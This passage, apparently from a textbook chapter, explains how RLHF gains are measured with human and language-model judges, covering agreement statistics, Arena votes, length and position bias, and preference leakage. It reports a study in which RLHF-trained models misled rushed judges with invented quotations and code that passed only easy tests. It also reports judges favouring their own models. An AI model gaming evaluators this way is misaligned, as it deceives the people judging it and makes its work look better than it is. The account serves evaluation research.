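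The judges then need instructions. In InstructGPT's final evaluation, labelers could put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or loans. Labelers following these rules could still disagree about the two replies to the gardener. The long reply contains bad watering advice, but the stakes are low, and a labeler could reasonably think the extra tips make it much more helpful. Another could mark it down for length, since the instructions also describe overlong answers as unhelpful.

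The evaluator hides the models' names so that judges can't favour a familiar company, and randomises the order of the answers so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't help either model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) also made sure that nobody judged the same question twice, because a judge who has already worked out the answer has an advantage the second time. Even with the names hidden, a judge can probably recognise a model by its style, such as frequent bold headings, after a few dozen comparisons.

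Judges also need a rule for ties. InstructGPT's labelers marked a tie when two answers were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, and it wasn't clear which would do more harm. Judges can disagree more often about whether to call a tie than about which answer is better. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, asked judges to compare pairs of coding answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone. On ordinary benchmark prompts, judges agreed on 57% of all choices, and on 79% after the researchers dropped those that either judge had called a tie.

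Finally, the evaluator has to set a time limit and check that people are paying attention. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, included answers to a different prompt, and their annotators rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. This check catches people who click at random, but annotators can pass it by glancing at the topic. For a stricter check, Wen and colleagues gave 45 recruits a practice round of ten questions with known answers and kept 35, dropping those who were often wrong and especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued.

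### What agreement between judges means

The labelers whose work trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% (±1.5) of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a held-out group from the same vendors. These labelers had produced no training data, and they agreed with one another on 77.3% (±1.3) of comparisons. In an earlier project on summaries, the researchers had agreed with one another on 73% (±4), so both groups of labelers were about as consistent as the researchers.

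Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Suppose that every pair of answers has a correct verdict and that each labeler independently reaches it with probability q. Then, ignoring ties,

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If labelers make independent mistakes and each picks the better response with probability q, an agreement rate of 72.6% gives a q of about 84%, and 77.3% gives about 87%. But labelers would also agree 72.6% of the time if they were unanimous on about 45% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. In the first case, a majority of five would reach the correct verdict about 97% of the time, while in the second, extra votes wouldn't help on over half the pairs because neither response is better. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by having several people judge the same pairs and checking whether the votes split evenly on some of them.

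Random disagreement pulls a win rate toward 50%, so it tends to hide an improvement. Biases that judges share are more dangerous because they raise agreement. If headings impress every labeler, they will all reward headings and so agree with one another. Agreement also doesn't measure skill. The held-out labelers hadn't taken the screening test, yet they agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did, by more than chance would explain, though the two groups may have judged different pairs.

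The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of the people who trained it. In a related test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers in their training group and 69.6% of the choices of labelers outside it. The preferences therefore carried over to other contractors, but these tests don't establish whether they carried over to customers.

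Ouyang and colleagues caution that the labelers were not the users who wrote the prompts. The labelers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, but that figure includes only the cases where they noticed a problem. If two labelers confidently misread a request in the same way, they will agree, and the data will not show the mistake.

### Annotators, experts and users

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by choosing different judges, but each choice has a cost.

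| | Paid annotators | Domain experts | Users judging their own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what the user wanted | Have to guess | Have to guess, with a better idea of what people in the field need | Yes |
| Can spot factual errors | Sometimes, given time | Most likely to, given time | Often not, if they asked because they didn't know |
| Follow common instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main limit | Haste and shared habits | Cost | Unknown motives and effort |

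The gardener knows whether the short reply was what they wanted, but may not know that watering every morning can rot seedlings. A horticulturist would know that, but might underestimate how much a worried beginner values reassurance. A paid annotator may lack both kinds of knowledge, but will apply the same rules to every prompt.

The best-known collection of users' votes comes from Arena. According to its leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025), the site opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. In 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

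Visitors see the names of the two models that answered their request only after voting for one answer, for a tie or for "both bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the rankings, which excludes comparisons in which visitors choose the models. The site draws new models after every vote, even within one conversation. In later rounds, the new models continue from earlier models' answers, so the vote partly depends on those answers too. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes are the first in their session.

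Arena turns the votes into Bradley–Terry ratings. It compares whole models, so the ratings can measure the effect of RLHF only if a developer enters checkpoints from before and after that training. Companies can also test unreleased models there under codenames, then choose to release the version that voters liked best. The site keeps changing what it counts. For example, image comparisons from agent sessions began to count toward the image rankings in October 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

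### Adjusting votes for style

Arena's voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimate this effect by adding four style terms to the rating model:

P(left wins) = σ( β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

Each β is a model's strength. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold type and lists, and the γ terms are how strongly voters respond to each difference. The regression estimates all the β and γ terms together from the votes. For length, z is based on

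(length of left − length of right) / (length of left + length of right)

Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens (words or parts of words) scores only 0.02 against one of 500, while an answer of 40 tokens scores 0.33 against one of 20.

Suppose that γ for length were 1 and two models were equally strong and formatted their answers alike. If one always wrote twice as much as the other, it would win 58% of the votes. The extra length would raise its ordinary rating but not its adjusted one.

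Length influenced the real votes much more than formatting did. After Arena adjusted for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment.

Li and colleagues warn that the adjustment relies on observed votes, not on an experiment that varied the style. If a longer answer is better because, for example, it shows its reasoning, the regression can attribute some of that quality to length. This is a particular risk in measuring RLHF, which may make answers both longer and more complete. Both the raw and adjusted win rates are therefore worth reporting, though the true gain may not lie between them. Arena later applied the same method to the sentiment of answers and gives the same warning.

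Some influences on people's judgments don't appear in the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time, since people may prefer an answer because it arrived sooner.

### Confident wording and missed errors

None of these adjustments checks whether an answer is true. Hosking and colleagues studied how well ordinary annotators account for factual errors. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models and from the datasets' reference texts. One group of annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 by their own standards, while a different group marked it for ten kinds of error.

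The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. Raters may have missed these errors or not cared about them, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which. Either way, a model could make more factual errors with little effect on its preference score.

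Asking about facts separately doesn't fully solve the problem. When annotators saw an answer that belonged to a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't make its statements false. Their bad overall impression of the answer seems to have affected their factuality ratings. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly reports that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately made model judges better at assessing accuracy but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments.

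In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. Annotators assessed the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Excluding refusals, the annotators found fewer factual errors overall than the researchers did, and they missed more in the authoritative answers. The annotators reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

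The researchers' own checks are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were looking for, and they admit their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. This could mean that people reward assertiveness or that good answers come across as assertive.

The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differ in size, maker and data, and Cohere had also tuned Command on preference scores. Comparing an SFT checkpoint with its RLHF successor would be a much better test. If RLHF does have this effect, judges would like the tone and overlook more errors, both of which would distort a human win rate.

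### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on tasks with known answers, so they could measure how often people approved an answer and how often it was right. They used two tasks:

- In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, whose answer key reflects the judgement of three to five people with no time limit.
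- In programming, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection that supplies 34 tests per problem on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs, then trained both with PPO. They tried two reward models for question answering. One learned from people's assessments of similar arguments, and the other from 38,716 general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human assessments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated their judges. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

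Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced the answer. Each task had 250 questions.

| | Questions, reward from assessed arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
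| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

(The last two rows cover only questions that both models got wrong.)

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three experiments. An evaluator who looked only at human approval would have reported an improvement in each.

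The table also allows a rough estimate of which mistakes became more common. If correctness stayed exactly constant, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by half the sum of the changes in the approval and error rates. For programming, that is 14.4 points, the whole increase in errors. With the reward from assessed arguments, it is 10.8 points of the 15.6-point increase, so judges also rejected more correct answers, perhaps partly because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection.

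The judges' comments and the answers suggest how RLHF had this effect. The SFT model's arguments for wrong choices often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and sometimes included convincing but made-up quotations and statistics. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so the judges relied more on their own simple tests. In one example, the RLHF model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The SFT model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

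Wen and colleagues also checked other explanations:

- **A few gullible judges.** Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two question-answering experiments and for 90% in programming. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, so the programming result, with only ten judges, is the least certain.
- **Less effort.** Judges used the full three minutes per question for both models. They spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.
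- **A fault in the training.** When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose, and the judges approved far fewer additional wrong answers. The imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to be responsible.

### How far the result extends

Judges had three minutes with a QuALITY passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they had to rely heavily on the argument. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on more than 40% of two-choice questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who could read the whole passage might have resisted the better arguments. The time limits are still relevant to RLHF in practice, because many people who compare answers spend only a minute or so on them.

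The programming reward is also less typical of RLHF than the other two. Training a model to pass two easy tests will produce programs that pass easy tests. Wen and colleagues did show that the reward correlated with their judges' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two judges and 0.49 between the judges and true correctness. But a reward model trained on comparisons of whole programs might have rewarded other signs of quality.

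The question-answering experiments may have a more basic weakness. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and answer options as input to the model, but not the passage, and the reward model's listed input omits the passage too. The list may be abbreviated, since some of the model's arguments do quote the passage. But if the reward model wasn't given the passage, it could not have penalised invented quotations, and training would have done little to discourage them. A replication should give both models the passage, vary the time limit, and use larger models, since both had only 7 billion parameters.

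The increases of 18 to 24 points in approved wrong answers are also imprecise. Each experiment had about 100 questions that both models got wrong. With one judgement per answer, the margin of error on each increase would be about 13 points, which is smaller than the increases themselves. Judges also assessed one answer at a time. Seeing a rival answer alongside might have exposed some errors, so the results don't translate directly into win rates.

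Despite these limits, the experiment shows that RLHF can raise human approval without making answers more correct, at least when judges are rushed and the reward is imperfect. It doesn't show how much of the typical gain in approval from RLHF comes without a gain in correctness.

### Judging for someone else

People who try out models informally avoid one weakness of paid annotation, because they know what they want. Itzhak and colleagues call such informal trials "vibe-testing". They surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what they expected from its benchmark scores.

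To imitate the practice, the researchers rewrote coding prompts for invented users, such as a beginner or an advanced developer, and had model judges choose the better answer for each user. When the judges chose for the beginner with the original prompt, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Rewording the prompt neutrally raised this to only 6%, while rewriting it to reflect the beginner's needs raised it to 77%.

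Six graduate students judged 32 comparisons from the study, taking the point of view of the invented user in each. Two students chose the same result 94% of the time on the original prompts but only 40% of the time on the personalised prompts, which was no better than chance.

This drop rests on only eight personalised comparisons, and agreement varied greatly between pairs of students. The 94% is also inflated, since the researchers had left out very long answers and comparisons on which the model judges disagreed too much. The students said they had skimmed some of the long answers and found it hard to judge needs they didn't share. A real beginner might have found the choice easy. Itzhak and colleagues reasonably call the personalised result inconclusive. If a larger study found the same drop, it would suggest that paid annotators are poor substitutes for users whenever a request depends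 on personal needs, which would make the caution about InstructGPT's labelers much more serious.

### When a vote is enough

A human win rate measures how often a particular group of people, given particular instructions and a set amount of time, chose one model's answers over another's. For some qualities, this is very close to what the evaluator wants to know. A reader's opinion, preferably that of the person who made the request, is the best available evidence of whether a birthday poem is charming or an explanation is easy to follow.

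A judge's vote is much weaker evidence when learning more would change the judge's mind. For example, a gardener might vote for a long reply about growing seedlings and regret it when the seedlings rot. This risk applies to code, calculations, medical and legal advice, and summaries of documents the judge hasn't read. If a program or an answer key can check the result, the evaluator should use it and report it separately from the vote. Otherwise, the judges need the relevant knowledge, access to sources and enough time to use them.

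Expert judges still need enough time. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study knew Python and could run the code, but they still misjudged almost half of the RLHF model's programs. The people who made QuALITY's answer key didn't need special knowledge of each passage, because they could read it without hurrying.

An evaluator who can't check the answers to every prompt carefully can have experts count both models' errors on a random sample of prompts. The evaluator can also give some of the judges ten times as long. If the RLHF model's lead shrinks with the extra time, part of that lead came from errors the judges hadn't noticed.

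## Language models as judges

Careful human judgement is too slow and expensive for comparing dozens of checkpoints, so most developers use a model judge. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 answers, which would cost $50,000 for people to judge and $100 for a model. At that price, an evaluator can afford enough prompts to make the margin of error very small, but more prompts don't remove a judge's bias toward one model.

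### What a judge receives and returns

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives instructions, the user's request and two answers labelled A and B. It usually writes a short explanation, then chooses A, B or a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) gives a typical example. A user asks for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. Answer A, from the base model LLaMA 13B, keeps repeating that the money supply increases. Answer B, from Vicuna 13B, covers interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, chooses B and describes it as relevant and accurate.

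B is clearly the better answer, but its claim that the purchases may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans is wrong, because they normally lower them. GPT-4 chose B but missed this error.

In the scored form, the judge grades a single answer, for example from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench. Saha and colleagues give an example in which the judge praises an answer as accurate and up to date even though it contains an error. The question is whether a user can give ChatGPT information in a chat to get better answers. The answer says yes but wrongly calls this "training" the model, when information in a chat doesn't change the model's weights. When there are many models, scoring requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two answers.

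A judge can also receive a reference answer. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it was given a solution it had produced separately. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own but was misled by the answers it was grading.

A judge may give the same answer different scores across repeated queries, especially if the question is subjective. Saha and colleagues developed a method that spends more queries on the answers whose scores vary most. It needed about half as many queries as the closest practical alternative to reach the same worst-case error. Repeated scoring only reduces random variation, however, and doesn't correct a consistent bias such as favouring long answers.

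### The early case for model judges

Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They then calculated how often GPT-4 agreed with a person and how often two people agreed. These are the figures for the first turn of each conversation:

| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
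| Two people | 63% | 81% |

GPT-4's 85% agreement with human judges, which researchers often cite as evidence that a model can replace them, covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. The rest involved a tie or a GPT-4 verdict that changed with the order of the answers.

Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The six models ranged from an untuned base model to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. An SFT model and its RLHF successor are usually much more alike, so agreement when comparing them will probably be closer to 70%.

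When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or its explanations may simply have been persuasive. Wen and colleagues' experiments with human judges are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 65% of the time, while people agreed with each other 66% of the time. Both figures are much lower than 85%, probably because the answers in each pair came from the same SFT model. The researchers then built 13 simulated annotators by varying the model and the prompt. These cost $6 per 1,000 judgements, about a fiftieth of what human judgements cost.

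They also trained models with several methods, once on simulated preferences and once on human ones, and compared the two rankings of the methods. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 when they included only the models they had trained themselves. This is good evidence that a judge can identify the better training method when the differences are large. It doesn't show that the judge measures the size of an improvement correctly, because a judge could overestimate every gain and still produce the same ranking.

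### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree often even if neither can tell good answers from bad ones. In Yanjia Li's test on act-as prompts, the RLHF model won 89% of comparisons with the SFT model. If people had also preferred the RLHF model in 89% of comparisons, a judge that always picked it without reading the answers would have agreed with them 89% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

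κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept the same proportion of each verdict but assigned its verdicts at random. For the judge that always picks the RLHF model, chance agreement is also 89%, so κ is 0. If both judges split their verdicts evenly between two answers, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed agreement of 85% gives a κ of 0.70.

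Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) used kappa in a much larger study, *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges, from nine providers, on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preferences, JudgeBench has answers labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has pairs of chosen and rejected answers. On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51.

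Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because there are three possible verdicts. That explains only part of the gap, since 85% observed agreement would then give a κ of 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84.8% agreement and a κ of 0.489, which corresponds to observed agreement of only about 66%. The 84.8% probably leaves out the comparisons that people had called ties, while κ includes them. If so, roughly half of the 36-point gap comes from ties and half from chance.

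Two people also have a low κ with each other, so the judges' low κ doesn't mean that they are much worse than people. Applying the same chance rate to the 2023 figures with ties included gives a κ of about 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.45 between two people. The best 2026 judge reached 0.51. MT-Bench can hardly show progress in judging because people disagree so often about its answers. *PRBench* (2025) compares judges with people directly, on professional tasks that experts grade against written criteria. GPT-4.1 had an average κ of 0.605 with two experts, and the experts had 0.589 with each other.

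On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The judges' ranking also changed between benchmarks. Norman and colleagues write in their summary that judges moved by up to 14 places, but their results show a move of 15 for Llama 3.3 70B, which was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Many smaller moves mean little, since neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by only 0.006 on average. But Llama's κ of 0.28 on JudgeBench is far below the leaders', so its verdicts would be poor evidence that RLHF had made answers more correct, though it matches people's preferences about as well as the best judges.

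### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours an answer because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs and favoured the first answer in another 30%. An early version of Claude was consistent for only 24% of pairs and favoured the first answer in 75%.

Newer judges differ widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent of the 16 judges they tested for repeatability, scoring 0.992 out of 1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, so a high repeatability score doesn't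 show that a judge's verdicts are right.

To see how much damage such a bias can do, suppose that a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 38.4% of pairs, which would give the first answer 69.2% of wins overall, as with Qwen 3 8B. On the other pairs, it picks the better answer, and the RLHF model's answer is better 70% of the time. The measured win rate then depends on the order:

| Position of the RLHF model's answer | Measured win rate |
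|---|---|
| Always first | 82% |
| Always second | 43% |
| Each position half the time | 62% |

The standard remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. Randomising the order needs only half as many judgments and works for large prompt sets. Both methods stop the bias from favouring one model, but neither recovers the information lost on pairs where the judge ignored the content. In the example, a true win rate of 70% becomes 62% even with balanced positions, so a biased judge can hide a real improvement.

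### Length bias

A judge has length bias if it rates longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each rated the padded version higher in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* changed only the instructions to the model being judged. When asked to be concise, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers. When asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Some of the difference may reflect useful detail, but a 41-point gap from changing one sentence of instructions is larger than most published gains from RLHF.

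By contrast, Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in the 21 judges they tested. They measured it as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the answers, and that correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that judges have become much less sensitive to length, but caution that they used only one set of judging instructions and turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it.

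The correlations are surprisingly close to zero for every judge, which is another reason for caution. Even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation if the better answers also tended to be longer, and MT-Bench compares strong assistants with a base model that often gives poor, repetitive answers. The low values may come from the way the study combined the two orders or measured length. A correlation also can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Repeating the padded-list test on current judges would be more convincing because it changes the length while keeping the information the same. Until someone does this for a particular judge, evaluators should still check whether length affects the result.

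### What a length-controlled win rate assumes

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length. It starts from the judge's probability of preferring the evaluated model on each prompt and fits this formula:

P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ )

The terms inside the brackets separate three influences on the verdict:

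- θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, the model it is compared with.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of d across the prompts. The tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less. It equals 0.76 when d is one standard deviation and 0.96 when d is two. φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length.
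- γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and ψ measures how much this affects the model's chances.

The method first estimates γ for each prompt from the results of all the models on the leaderboard. It then estimates θ, φ and ψ separately for each model. Finally, it sets d to zero, which removes the length term, and averages σ(θ + ψ · γ) over the prompts. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models being compared turns 60% into 40%.

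Suppose that an RLHF model wins 65% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.62. Its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.5. Ignoring prompt difficulty, length accounts for 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38 of the log-odds, leaving 0.24, or a win rate of about 56%.

Like Arena's adjustment for style, this one can treat quality as bias. The regression estimates φ from whether the model does better on prompts where its answers are unusually long. If RLHF has taught the model to write more when it has more useful advice to give, φ will include the value of that advice, so the adjustment will remove part of a real improvement.

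The adjustment can also remove too little of the judge's length bias. If RLHF makes nearly every answer longer by the same amount, the length term is almost constant, and the regression can't distinguish it from θ. The method also pulls φ slightly toward zero, so that developers can't exploit the correction by cutting off their model's bad answers. Either way, some of the bias remains in θ, and the adjusted win rate is still too high.

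The adjustment made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate became 41.9% when it was told to be concise and 51.6% when it was told to be detailed, a much smaller gap than before. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a difference this large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Chatbot Arena's voters also respond to length, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the adjustment isolates quality.

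The largest falls in rank were among open models that had gone through RLHF. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* describes this as consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for length. The adjustment would also lower these models' ranks if RLHF had made their answers fuller. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator can ask people to mark which of the added passages are correct and useful, or ask both checkpoints for answers of a fixed length and compare those answers.

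### Judges that prefer related models

Developers have long suspected that models favour their own answers. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges gave it, and Claude gave itself a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers considered the data too limited to establish a general bias.

A judge may also favour models that were trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They then compared these "student" models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with the three original models as judges.

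The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge than with the rival's teacher. For each student, it is the win rate according to its own teacher minus its average win rate across both judges, divided by that average. The final score is the mean of the two students' scores. If each student won 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other, the score would be (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

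For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6%, roughly equivalent to win rates of 62% and 38%. An evaluator could therefore reverse the winner by changing the judge. But the score was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't appear in every pair. It also weakened as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
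|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so they probably weren't favouring them deliberately. But the answers did carry recognisable features, because a small classifier could identify a student's teacher from them 82% of the time. In a follow-up test, another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features while keeping the content. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the preference seems to be for a familiar style.

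The leakage score does not use human judgments as a reference, so it can show that two judges disagree in a predictable direction, but not which of them is closer to what people prefer.

Much of the judge's preference should cancel out when comparing an SFT model with its RLHF successor if both learned from the same written answers. It doesn't cancel out if the RLHF stage used preferences from the judge or a related model. Li and colleagues tested a version of this case by training students on human-written answers and then applying DPO with each teacher's preferences. The leakage score was 5.2%, much lower than after SFT on the teachers' answers but large enough to matter when measuring a small improvement.

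The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from a family that supplied neither the training answers nor the preferences. Developers often don't disclose where their data came from, so an outside evaluator should use at least two unrelated judges and report their results separately. Prompting the judge to avoid the bias didn't help in the *Preference Leakage* experiments. The most effective correction, adjusting the judge's scores using separate examples, reduced the excess of errors in favour of related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

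### Judging equally good answers

If RLHF changes only the style of an answer, an ideal judge would call a tie. Zheng and colleagues found that judges did call a tie when the two answers were identical. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, June 2026) extended this check. Dark current is the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness, and here it means a preference between two identical answers.

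In their main experiment, two Qwen judges compared 102 answers with exact copies of themselves, under neutral and strict instructions. Neither judge ever preferred one copy. In a smaller exploratory test, three judges compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements. Each judge saw every pair in both orders:

| Judge | Verdicts that weren't ties | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | Tie in one order only |
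|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 2 pairs | 58 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99% | 27 pairs | 32 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26% | 0 pairs | 5 pairs | 21 pairs |

Llama's preferences were almost entirely position bias, which swapping the order of the answers would remove. Qwen2.5 14B is more worrying for a test of RLHF because it preferred the same answer in both orders for 27 pairs, and swapping wouldn't remove these preferences. If they were for a style that RLHF produces, the RLHF model would score above 50% without having improved.

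However, the answers may not have been equally good, since one could have been clearer even though both met the same requirements. Usami and colleagues exclude such pairs from their main results because nobody had independently confirmed that they were equivalent. They ran a stricter test with 96 pairs of computer programs that they had verified were equivalent on every permitted input. Three newer judges, instructed to ignore style, rated every pair a tie. Judges can therefore ignore wording when the criterion is precise, but "helpfulness" is rarely a precise criterion.

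Stricter instructions reduce a judge's false preferences but also make it miss more real differences. On the checklist pairs, they cut Qwen2.5 32B's false preferences from 26% to zero, but it spotted a single missing requirement only 50% of the time, down from 94%. In the main experiment, the same judge compared 102 pairs twice each, and the benchmark marked one answer in each pair as better. With strict instructions, the judge picked the worse answer 16 times instead of 35, but it picked the better answer 120 times instead of 168 because it called many more ties.

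A judge's overall score can also hide a weakness on one kind of request. In a further test of 485 pairs, another Qwen judge, given strict instructions, agreed with the benchmark on 80% of all judgements but on only 38% of those about following precise instructions. That judge could easily miss a drop in instruction following like the one IFEval measured in NVIDIA's model after RLHF.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

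An evaluator can estimate a judge's errors by having people judge a sample of the same pairs. In a comparison between an SFT model and an RLHF model, the judge's sensitivity is how often it picks the RLHF answer when people prefer that answer, and its specificity is how often it picks the SFT answer when people prefer that one.

The judge awards the RLHF model a win either correctly or by mistake, so

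observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that the RLHF model wins 62% of comparisons, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.65. People then prefer the RLHF answer in (0.62 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35), or about 49%, of comparisons, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the judge's errors. Out of 100 pairs, the judge picks the RLHF answer on 44 of the 49 where people prefer it, and on 18 of the 51 where people prefer the SFT answer.

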